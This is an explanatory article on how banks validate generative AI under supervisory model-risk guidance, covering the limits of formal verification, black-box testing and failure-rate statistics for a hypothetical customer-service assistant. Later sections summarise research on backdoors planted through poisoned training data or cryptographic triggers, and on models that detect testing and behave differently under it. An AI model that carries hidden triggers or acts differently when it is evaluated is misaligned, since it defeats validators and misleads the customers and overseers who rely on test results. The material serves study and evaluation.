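# Independent validation of generative AI: judging fitness for a stated use when correctness cannot be proved

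## What independent validation is and what generative AI changes

Independent model validation means that people who did not build a model judge whether it is fit for its stated use. The best-known written account of the practice comes from United States bank supervisors, who wrote it for models that turn numbers into other numbers, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, the value of a bond, or the loss a trading desk might suffer on a bad day. Since 2023 banks have also been building on generative AI, models that produce text or other content in reply to a request. Nobody can fully specify what such a system should do, or prove that it does it. A validator can still collect evidence that bounds its behaviour and decide whether those bounds are good enough for a particular job. Practitioners disagree about how much that decision is worth, and some doubt that it should be called validation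 at all.

Validation differs from verification, which means checking that a system meets a written specification. For example, a bank's specification for a late-fee program might be to charge 2 percent of the overdue amount, up to 30 dollars. Verifying the program means checking that it does exactly this, and the rule is simple enough that a mathematician could prove it for every possible amount. Validating the program means checking whether it suits the bank's purpose. If the card contracts cap the fee at 25 dollars, the program passes verification but fails validation, because the specification is wrong.

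Supervisors use "verification" and "validation" more loosely. The field's founding document, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), uses "verify" in its definition of validation, which covers all activities "intended to verify that models are performing as expected". It also has a narrower term, process verification, for checks that the data feeds are accurate, that the code is correct and that nobody can change the code without leaving a record.

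### SR 11-7, SR 26-2 and effective challenge

Bankers know the 2011 document as SR 11-7. The OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks) already had guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and added guidance on model validation in 2000. SR 11-7 widened the subject to everything a bank does with a model, from design to daily use. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance is shorter and more lenient. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on unsafe practices. It does not cover generative AI. Both documents describe validators' work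 in much the same way, and banks have been trying to extend that description to generative AI.

Both texts trace model risk either to a model that is wrong or to the use of a sound model for a job it does not suit. Because even a sound model can be misused, validators always judge a model for a particular use.

Validators provide effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model, or its use, changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC described these qualities as competence, incentives and influence, and suggested that influence could be recognised by a pattern of actual cases in which a bank changed a model after validation. By that test, a validator whose excellent reports nobody acts on is not providing effective challenge. The two agencies generally wanted validators to have no part in building or using the model and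 no stake in whether it was found valid. They let developers do some of the testing, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work. SR 26-2 keeps the principle but relaxes these arrangements, putting more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation chart.

### The three components, on a credit-scoring model

Validators divide their work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) illustrates all three with lending models. To see how they fit together, suppose a simple model takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns the probability that the applicant will default within a year.

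To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design. They check whether the records used to build it are complete and represent current applicants. They also check whether each input relates sensibly to default. For example, a higher income should not, other things equal, raise the predicted risk. They change inputs slightly to see whether the prediction jumps, since a small change in income should not turn a low-risk applicant into a high-risk one. They also compare the model with a simpler one, because a bank needs a reason to accept complexity that it cannot easily explain. In the United States, explainability is partly a legal matter, because lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons and an opaque algorithm does not excuse them from doing so.

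Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators make this comparison for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If a model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 4 percent chance of default, about 80 should default. If defaults were independent, chance alone would keep the count between roughly 63 and 97 about 95 percent of the time, so a count of 130 would be strong evidence that the model understates the risk. In practice, the range is wider because defaults are not independent, and borrowers default together in a recession. An accurate total can also hide errors for particular groups of borrowers, so validators split the results by segment. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a model that is accurate for credit scores between 600 and 750 but fails below 500 and above 800.

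Ongoing monitoring continues such checks after launch, because applicants' incomes may shift, the bank may enter a new market, or loan officers may start overruling the score. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that a high rate of overrides often means the model needs revision. Because a one-year forecast can't be checked until the year is over, they also recommended early-warning measures (missed first payments could be one) to supplement back-testing.

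All of this depends on the correct answer eventually becoming known without anyone having to judge it. A borrower repays or defaults, and the bank records which. Even here the record is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### What breaks when the output is free text

A typical generative AI system might be a bank's customer-service assistant that answers questions about fees and card disputes from the bank's own documents. In this example, it holds 50,000 conversations a month and may not give advice or move money. It runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that the bank buys from a vendor. For each question, a search program finds relevant passages in the fee schedules and dispute rules, and the software passes them to the model with the question and the bank's standing instructions. The model writes a reply, and filters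 screen it before the customer sees it. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Wells Fargo worked out how the three components of SR 11-7 apply to systems of this kind.

Conceptual soundness is harder to judge for generative AI, first because there is no complete specification. The goal "answer correctly from the documents" does not settle what the assistant should do when two documents disagree or a customer has misdescribed the account, and no list of such cases would ever be complete. The validator also has little information about how the model was built. The vendor holds the training data and the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the output, and usually discloses little about how it produced them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think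 it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of so much data. Techniques that show how much each input contributed to a credit score do exist for text, but they work word by word and require a lot of computation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues regard explaining the model's behaviour as a whole as an unsolved research problem.

Validators can still inspect much of the system. The bank chose the foundation model, wrote the instructions, selected the documents and set up the search, and validators can ask it to justify each choice. They can also still ask whether a simpler model would do as well, which may be their most useful question. For the assistant, the simpler alternative would be a search page that displays the relevant paragraph of the fee schedule without composing an answer. If customers do just as well with that page, the generative model adds risk without benefit.

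Generative AI affects outcomes analysis most, because no later event, such as a loan default, shows whether an answer was right. If a customer asks a bank's AI assistant how long she has to dispute a charge, a good reply could be one sentence or three paragraphs, and a reply with the right deadline could still omit an important condition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues break the quality of such answers into parts: how many of the reply's statements the retrieved passages support, how closely the reply fits the question, and whether the search found the right passages. A person, a fixed rule or another AI model has to score each part, and any of these judges can be wrong, whereas a bank's record of a default seldom is. Human scoring is expensive, so banks turn to AI judges, whose error rates they must then measure against human scores. The validator therefore has to assess both the assistant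 and the judge, while the validator of a credit model has only the model to assess.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Many applications choose at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. The same question can therefore produce the right deadline in one run and a wrong one in the next, so one correct reply doesn't show that later replies will be correct. Recording the random settings helps, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues caution that the test and live environments may still produce different outputs from the same prompt and settings. They suggest measuring how closely repeated replies agree in meaning when exact repetition is impossible, though a system can be consistently wrong.

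Generative AI also makes the range of inputs harder to test. A credit model has too many possible applicants to test them all, but its inputs lie on scales. A validator can try low, middling and very high incomes and, if the model is well behaved, reason about the values in between. Free-text questions have no such order. A customer can ask about the foreign-transaction fee with misspellings, in anger, or halfway through a complaint about something else, and success on one wording does not guarantee success on another. Validators do test altered wordings, with deliberate synonyms and spelling mistakes, but these tests cover only the alterations that somebody thought of.

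Monitoring, like validation, lacks an answer key to check outputs against. A customer who got a wrong deadline may find out months later, when the bank refuses her dispute, or may never connect the two, so complaints will undercount the errors. The model may also change after validation. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) lists three assumptions of classical model risk management: that parameters stay fixed between validations, that models work in isolation with well-defined inputs and outputs, and that historical back-tests measure performance. It argues that generative models violate all three at once. That is too strong for the first assumption, since a bank that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep it fixed for as long as it likes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) says the older regime assumed,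 largely implicitly, that a validated model gives stable outputs between reviews. Yet SR 11-7 already called for a review at least once a year and for fresh validation after any material change. The new difficulty is that the vendor can change the model on its own timetable, and the bank may not hear of it.

How much of established validation practice fails depends more on the model's output than on the technology. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate language models that give a bounded output, such as a category, from those that compose new text. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, reports a successful validation, along the lines of SR 11-7, of a language model that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening. The result is encouraging, but the case is a favourable one because an investigator can establish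 whether an alert concerns a sanctioned party. The assistant's output can't be checked against a definite answer in this way.

### Validating an application for a stated use

A scoring model does one thing, but the foundation model under the assistant could equally summarise complaints, draft marketing copy or write code. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) calls such a model a "do-it-all machine". It can be judged valid only for a stated use, because the use determines what counts as a failure. An invented deadline does little harm in a draft that a lawyer will check, but in a reply to a customer with a disputed charge it can cost her the money. The use also determines the operational profile, which is the mix of requests and conditions the system will meet, and therefore which tests are worth running.

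A more mechanical reason is that what reaches the customer depends on the whole application: the model, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the filters and any human review. If the document store contains last year's fee schedule, the assistant will quote the wrong fee even if the model copies it perfectly. A filter may also stop an error the model makes. Tests of the model alone would miss both the outdated fee and the effect of the filter.

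In 2011, before anyone sold a foundation model, the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in SR 11-7 that "banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products". A vendor's general test results still help a bank choose between models, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues want validators to review what others have published about a foundation model's weaknesses. Such evidence can more easily show that a model is unfit for a use than that it is fit.

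The stated use therefore has to exist on paper before validation starts. The OCC (2026) put a defined purpose and permitted use first among the sixteen components of the framework that it gave its examiners in November 2026, which covers mainly generative systems and agents (systems that take actions). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may record what a system is designed to do and not to do, who or what may invoke it, which data it may reach, which actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new official term for what it used to call artificial intelligence.)

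For the assistant, that paper would list the customers, the two subjects, the bank's documents as the only source of answers, and the bans on advice and on moving money. It would also state the bank's decision that the assistant may give a materially wrong fee or deadline in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, where "materially" means that a customer who relied on the answer could lose money or miss the deadline. At 50,000 conversations a month, this limit allows 50 such conversations a month, or 600 a year. The bank has to accept these errors in advance and decide how it will find and compensate the affected customers. Because the limit applies to whole conversations, the error rate for single answers has to be lower. If a typical conversation contained four answers about fees or deadlines, each equally likely to be wrong and independent of the rest, only about 1 answer in 4,000 could be wrong.

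## What can be proved and what cannot

A proof would be the strongest evidence that the assistant stays within the bank's limit, because it would cover every possible conversation, including those nobody tested. A proof requires a formal specification, which defines acceptable behaviour mathematically, and a formal model of the system, which defines how inputs become outputs. It usually also requires a formal model of the system's surroundings. The bank's late-fee program has all three. Its specification is a line of arithmetic, its code serves as the model of the system, and the only assumption about its surroundings is that the overdue amount will be a number.

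For a language model, the system itself is the easiest part to describe. A neural network is a fixed sequence of simple calculations, so the weights and the code that runs them form an almost exact description. But the vendor holds both and the bank can't see them, so the bank can't prove anything about the calculations.

The specification is a bigger obstacle. If every reply were a single number, the bank could require that number to equal the fee in the current schedule. For free text, it would first need a mathematical definition of which fee the customer meant, whether "you may not be charged" states a fee, and which omitted conditions matter. Nobody has such a definition. The assistant's surroundings are no easier to describe mathematically. The bank's limit of 1 conversation in 1,000 is a share of real conversations, so proving that the assistant meets it would require a description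 of what customers write and how often they write it.

### What neural-network verification can establish

Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, most often that small changes to an input do not change the output. If a network recognises a stop sign in a photo, a verification tool tries to prove that it will still recognise the sign in every version of the photo where no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

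Many tools prove properties of a neural network by computing the range of its possible outputs. Take a tiny network that calculates 2x − 3y + 1 and answers "yes" if the result is positive. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2, the result can't fall below 2(0.4) − 3(0.2) + 1 = 1.2, so the answer is "yes" for every input in those ranges. A real network has many layers of such sums, and between layers it typically replaces negative numbers with zero or applies another nonlinear function. The computed ranges tend to get looser with each layer. When they are too loose to determine the answer, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one in which a certain number is negative and one in which it is positive, and computes ranges for each case separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks are hard to verify.

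The neural networks used in an annual verification contest are much smaller than current language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's tasks, each of which pairs a network with a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and in some of its tasks only a single pixel may vary. Language models are transformers, which have a more complicated design. The contest's dedicated transformer tasks use two image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which their proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow. A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 100,000 times that size. The contest's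 sentence-classification task uses a network with about 4,000 parameters. A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that a tool can verify it, because a tool may run out of time on any task.

Even if the tools caught up, this kind of proof would help the bank only a little. A robust network gives the same answer across a range of inputs, but that answer can be wrong. The two transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Text also lacks a good measure of a small change. The transformer tasks let each colour value change by 1/255, which nobody would notice, but changing "is" to "isn't" is a tiny edit that should change the answer.

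The contest also includes a set of tasks on generative networks that draw road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. To state this requirement formally, the proposers attached a second network that estimates the distance in the finished picture, and the tools try to prove that the estimate matches the request. A successful proof shows that the vehicle is at the requested distance only if the second network's estimates are accurate, which the proof does not establish.

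Rounding also complicates verification, because the algorithms often assume exact arithmetic. In earlier contests, the allowance for rounding meant that a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026, but they acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

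### Proven bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. It assumes an oracle (a word list, a classifier or a person) that labels any reply as harmful or harmless. It also assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues.

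A model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a next token. Multiplying the model's probabilities along a path gives the probability of that reply. Nobody can search the whole tree, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 128 tokens would give 10^640 paths. But adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies that a search finds gives a proven lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply, because the sum can't exceed the true total. To find harmful replies quickly, Nazeri and colleagues steer the search with a pattern in the model's internal activations that tends to accompany them. If the steering is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

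In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with published weights, for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle flagged any reply that contained one of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, and the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to about 5 percent. With the same budget and settings, the search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million.

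This is a proof about a model that people use, and it can refute a claim that a model never does something. However, the bank needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply, and the method gives only a lower bound. Proving an upper bound would require a search to show that nearly all of the probability lies on harmless replies, for every prompt that customers might send. Nazeri and colleagues leave upper bounds to statistical methods. The bound is also only as meaningful as the oracle that classifies the replies. A word list flags a refusal that mentions the chemical and misses a harmful reply that uses a synonym. For the assistant, the oracle would have to recognise a materially wrong fee, which requires the missing specification.

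### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers conclude that the field should put far more effort into proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure.

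Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument with the weakness of testing. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. They want AI developers to have a similar theory, so that society can set a tolerable rate of harm and require developers to show they meet it.

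Under the proposal, the verifier can check the AI system's outputs, so nobody needs to understand the system itself. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their case on this in *Provably safe systems*. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and run the program only if a simple, trusted checker accepts the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy" to verify easily. On their plan, a bank would replace a system like the assistant with verified code, at least where errors matter most.

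The main objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, while the bank needs to know what will happen when people use it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but this did not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave the other 80 percent. A chatbot's surroundings are harder to model than a spacecraft's, because proving that a reply will mislead nobody would require modeling the people who read it and what they do next.

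Dickson also points out that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system the proof describes. This applies to the bank, whose vendor can change the model without notice.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a specification against "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, and that harm is itself a vague notion. They reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. But this bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, it is only 37 percent after 1,000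 steps.

One reader commented that Dickson's post attacks the most ambitious version of the proposal and neglects narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. That seems fair, and the narrow guarantees are the ones a bank can use today. But Dickson's objection holds for the assistant's answers, because even the proposal's supporters can't yet write the specification.

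Progress in AI has removed one of the older objections to formal proof, the labour involved. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro named writing the code and writing the proof as the two really hard steps. People had verified entire operating systems, such as the seL4 microkernel, but only with enormous effort. In 2026 AI systems can write long proofs that a checking program accepts, sometimes in days where experts would have needed years. This makes it realistic to verify far more ordinary software, provided someone can state what the software should do. "A helpful and accurate answer" still has no formal definition, so an AI prover has nothing to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also draft specifications and produce cases where two drafts differ. Someone would still have to do the validation, which means deciding which draft matches what the bank wants.

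### Proofs about the parts around the model

The assistant is not allowed to move money, and the bank can enforce this rule without proving anything about the language model. It can deny the assistant's software account permission to call the payment system, then verify the code that checks permissions. The guarantee holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker controls the conversation. But it depends on there being no other route to a payment, such as an employee who makes payments based on the assistant's messages.

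The bank can also restrict what the model can produce. Instead of writing a sentence about a fee, the model could return a short record containing the name of the fee and the type of account. Ordinary code would check that both entries are on an approved list, look up the amount and insert it into a fixed sentence. Someone could then prove that the amount on the screen always equals the amount in the schedule for that record. The model might still choose the wrong fee, but a wrong choice from a list is much easier to test for than an error in free text. The drawback is a more rigid assistant that can't explain an unusual case.

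Developers have built tools that enforce written rules while an agent runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) review several in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. AgentSpec, which gives developers a small language for writing such rules, prevented over 90 percent of unsafe runs by coding agents. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automated solver to enforce them. It achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline test cases. A bank might use such a rule to make an agent confirm a customer's identity before it shows a balance. However, perfect compliance covers only the written rules, and somebody still has to translate the policy into logic correctly.

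Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can be enough, because some facts become available only later. A system can check a planned action against policy before the agent looks at its surroundings, but it can check only afterwards whether conditions are suitable and whether the action stays within its limits. They propose three layers, each with a guarantee that the next one relies on. If each layer fails in at most 1 case in 100, at least 97 cases in 100 will be safe, however the failures are related. These guarantees are probabilities that someone must estimate from data. How to estimate them from records that are not independent, and how to keep them valid as conditions change, are open problems according to Bensalem and colleagues.

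Even sceptics of formal verification tend to favour verified software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write such software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### Why black-box tests cannot certify a model

Validators have to test whatever remains unproved, chiefly the quality of the answers. A bank that rents a model usually has only black-box access, so it sees the inputs and outputs but not the calculation between them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved that an estimate based on black-box tests can be badly wrong no matter how the tester analyses the results.

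The proof concerns a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a model to bad behaviour. Suppose the assistant always fails when a customer pastes in text from a new type of card statement, and never fails otherwise. The bank took its test questions mostly from older conversations, so this text appears in only 1 of 100,000 test inputs but in 1 of 20 conversations in use. Now imagine a second assistant that behaves the same way on every input without the trigger and never fails.

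One randomly chosen test misses the trigger with probability 0.99999. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 percent, so the bank has only about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. If every test misses it, the two assistants produce the same results, even though one fails in 5 percent of real conversations and the other in none.

The tester still has to name a failure rate. Any figure above 2.5 percent is off by more than 2.5 percentage points if the assistant is the safe one, and any figure below 2.5 percent is off by more than that if it is the faulty one. With identical results, picking a side is no better than tossing a coin, so the average error over the two assistants is at least half of 2.5 points, or 1.25. Allowing for the 10 percent chance of meeting the trigger lowers this to about 1.1 points, which is eleven times the bank's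 entire limit of 1 in 1,000. Srivastava's general formula for the minimum error is

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where m is the number of tests, ε is the trigger's share of test inputs, δ is its share of inputs in use, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. Here loss is simply the failure rate, so L is 1.

The problem comes from the mismatch between the tests and the use. If the bank had drawn its 10,000 tests from current conversations, about 500 of them would have contained the trigger. The result is therefore a strong argument for matching tests to the operational profile, but a weaker one against black-box testing itself.

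Srivastava also considers testers who choose each test based on earlier results. With the same figures, the proven minimum error for these testers is only about 2 in a million. The construction behind this bound places triggers at random, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing. To defeat such testers on a large scale, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that someone in the live environment can produce but the tester can't.

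These results all describe worst cases. They require the faulty model to match the safe one perfectly wherever the trigger is absent, and Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. An ordinary weakness will probably show up on other inputs too. For example, an assistant confused by the new statements may well make mistakes on similar documents, which a tester could notice.

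Access to the model's internals offers a way around the bound, because the model's calculation has to differ when the trigger is present. A probe, a small program that reads the internal activations, may detect that difference. Srivastava proves that a tester with a probe that beats chance can estimate the failure rate in use, given enough samples of that use. If the probe is right 95 percent of the time, then by his formula the tester needs about 1.2 million conversations from use, two years of the assistant's traffic, to estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Much of the advantage comes from those conversations, since a black-box tester who had them would also meet the trigger in 1 of every 20, and would find the problem if the judge recognised the failures.

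*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers without the key can't create an input that triggers the backdoor, so their queries won't reveal it. For certain learning algorithms that rely on random features, the trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can then detect it, even with the weights and training data. Inspecting the internals of a model trained with one of these algorithms therefore can't rule out a backdoor either.

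Many attackers plant a backdoor by adding examples with false labels to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that if training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. The defender needs access to the model's internals and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The result doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they don't enter through the labels. It is also of little use to the bank, which has no access to the internals and, before an incident, no examples of the trigger.

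### Confirmation by degrees

Earth scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s about computer models of groundwater and climate. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can show such a model to be true. Natural systems are open, so some inputs are always unknown, and different models can fit the same observations. A model may even predict correctly because two of its errors cancel out. In their view, successful predictions confirm a model only by degrees, and more numerous and varied successes give more reason to trust it. They objected to the word "validated" because it suggests that the matter is settled. A bank that judges a model fit for one use is not claiming that the model is true, but it relies on the same kind of support.

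Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. If a model can detect signs that it is being tested, a finite set of tests can't determine how it will behave elsewhere. Good results show only that it is one of the models that would behave well under those tests, and some of those models may behave badly in other conditions. Santos-Grueiro still considers such tests informative, since they can reveal failures and support claims about the conditions they cover. In the bank's case, 10,000 clean results are good evidence about customers who ask the kinds of questions in the test set, but poor evidence about the 1 in 20 who paste in the new statement.

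## How much a clean test result shows

Suppose the bank tests the assistant on a few thousand conversations and finds no materially wrong fee or deadline. The true failure rate, the share of real conversations with such an error, is probably not zero, because a system that rarely fails can easily pass a test of that length. The rate is also unlikely to be high, because the test would then have caught a failure. The bank can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

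### From no failures to an upper bound

If the failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence, and it solves the equation

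(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. The bank needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to bring the bound down to its limit of 1 in 1,000.

The 95 percent means that if the assistant did not meet the limit, a test of this length would have found a failure at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the assistant meets the limit.

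A test with a few failures can also support the claim if it is longer. With one failure, the bank looks for the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures or one is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Two failures add one more term. Statisticians call the result the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the table gives the test lengths and the chance that a satisfactory assistant would pass.

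| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant that fails half as often as the bank allows would therefore usually fail the shortest test. It would pass reliably only if its failure rate were several times lower than the limit or the test were much longer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example of a customer-support system that must fail in under 2.5 percent of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8 percent but the upper bound is 2.9 percent, so the evidence does not support accepting the system, though it does not show that the system fails too often either.

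The bank has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it planned for 3,000 conversations but extended the test to 4,740 after one failure and to 6,300 after a second, an assistant exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of passing at some point, instead of 5 percent.

### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight published suites of test prompts, most of them for safety. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the upper bound on its true rate of harmful replies is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce none 59 percent of the time, because 0.999^520 is 0.59. Even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, would miss such a model 12 percent of the time. For a rate of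 1 in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough to bring that chance below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

These figures depend only on the size of each suite and an assumed failure rate. One of the eight suites checks how often a model refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit therefore shows the most that suites of these sizes could establish and does not rank them by quality.

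Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one possible failure rate over another, using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other. If one model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and another on 1 in 200, the first passes 520 prompts without a failure about 0.5 percent of the time and the second about 7 percent, so a clean result favours the better model by about 14 to 1. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the models pass 95 and 97 percent of the time, and a clean result gives almost no evidence about which model the tester has.

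With rates this low, a single failure is far more informative than a clean result, since it is almost twice as likely to come from the worse model as from the better one. With the higher rates, however, one failure in 520 prompts favours the better model by about 7 to 1, because the worse model would typically fail about five times. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system can fail in that way.

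For the bank, 3,000 clean conversations favour a rate of 1 in 2,000 over a rate of 1 in 1,000 by only 4.5 to 1. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose the bank thinks the two rates equally likely beforehand, and launching an assistant with the higher rate would cost 100 times as much as delaying one with the lower rate. Kaur's rule then requires a ratio of 100 to 1, which takes about 9,200 clean conversations. The customary 95 percent standard does not depend on these costs.

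### Finding faults and estimating reliability

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile. Many tests are not, because they were designed to find faults rather than to estimate reliability. Testers looking for faults pick hard or suspicious cases, but to estimate reliability they have to sample each kind of case as often as it occurs in use, even though most cases will be dull. Zhao compares the two purposes to driving lessons, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and a driving examination, in which an examiner follows a set procedure to decide whether the learner can drive.

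Finding and removing many faults does not necessarily make a system much more reliable. In a study of nine large IBM software products, Adams (1984) found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

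A system can also be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Suppose the assistant makes a material error in 1 of 5,000 conversations about fees and 1 of 250 about disputes. If 10% of conversations are about disputes and the rest are about fees, the overall error rate is about 0.6 in 1,000, which is within the limit. If the share of disputes rises to 30%, perhaps after a wave of card fraud, the rate rises to over 1.3 in 1,000, even though the assistant has not changed.

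Before launch, the bank has no record of what customers ask the assistant. It could sample old chat logs and call transcripts, but people may write differently to a machine. Public test suites are a poor substitute. When Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent real attacks. Attackers adapt their inputs to a system's defences, so a bound from ordinary conversations does not cover attacks.

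The bank can test some kinds of conversation more often than they occur in practice. For example, it could make half the tests about disputes and then give each of those results less weight. Zhao accepts this method if the testers know how likely they were to choose each case. But weighting can't make up for a kind of conversation that the tests left out, such as the ones with the new card statement in the earlier example.

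### Paraphrases and updates

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the bank writes 300 scenarios and has a language model reword each one to give 10 versions, for a total of 3,000 conversations. If the assistant correctly explains the foreign-transaction fee in one version, it will probably do so in the other nine. Rewording is still worthwhile, but those nine versions add less information than nine new scenarios would.

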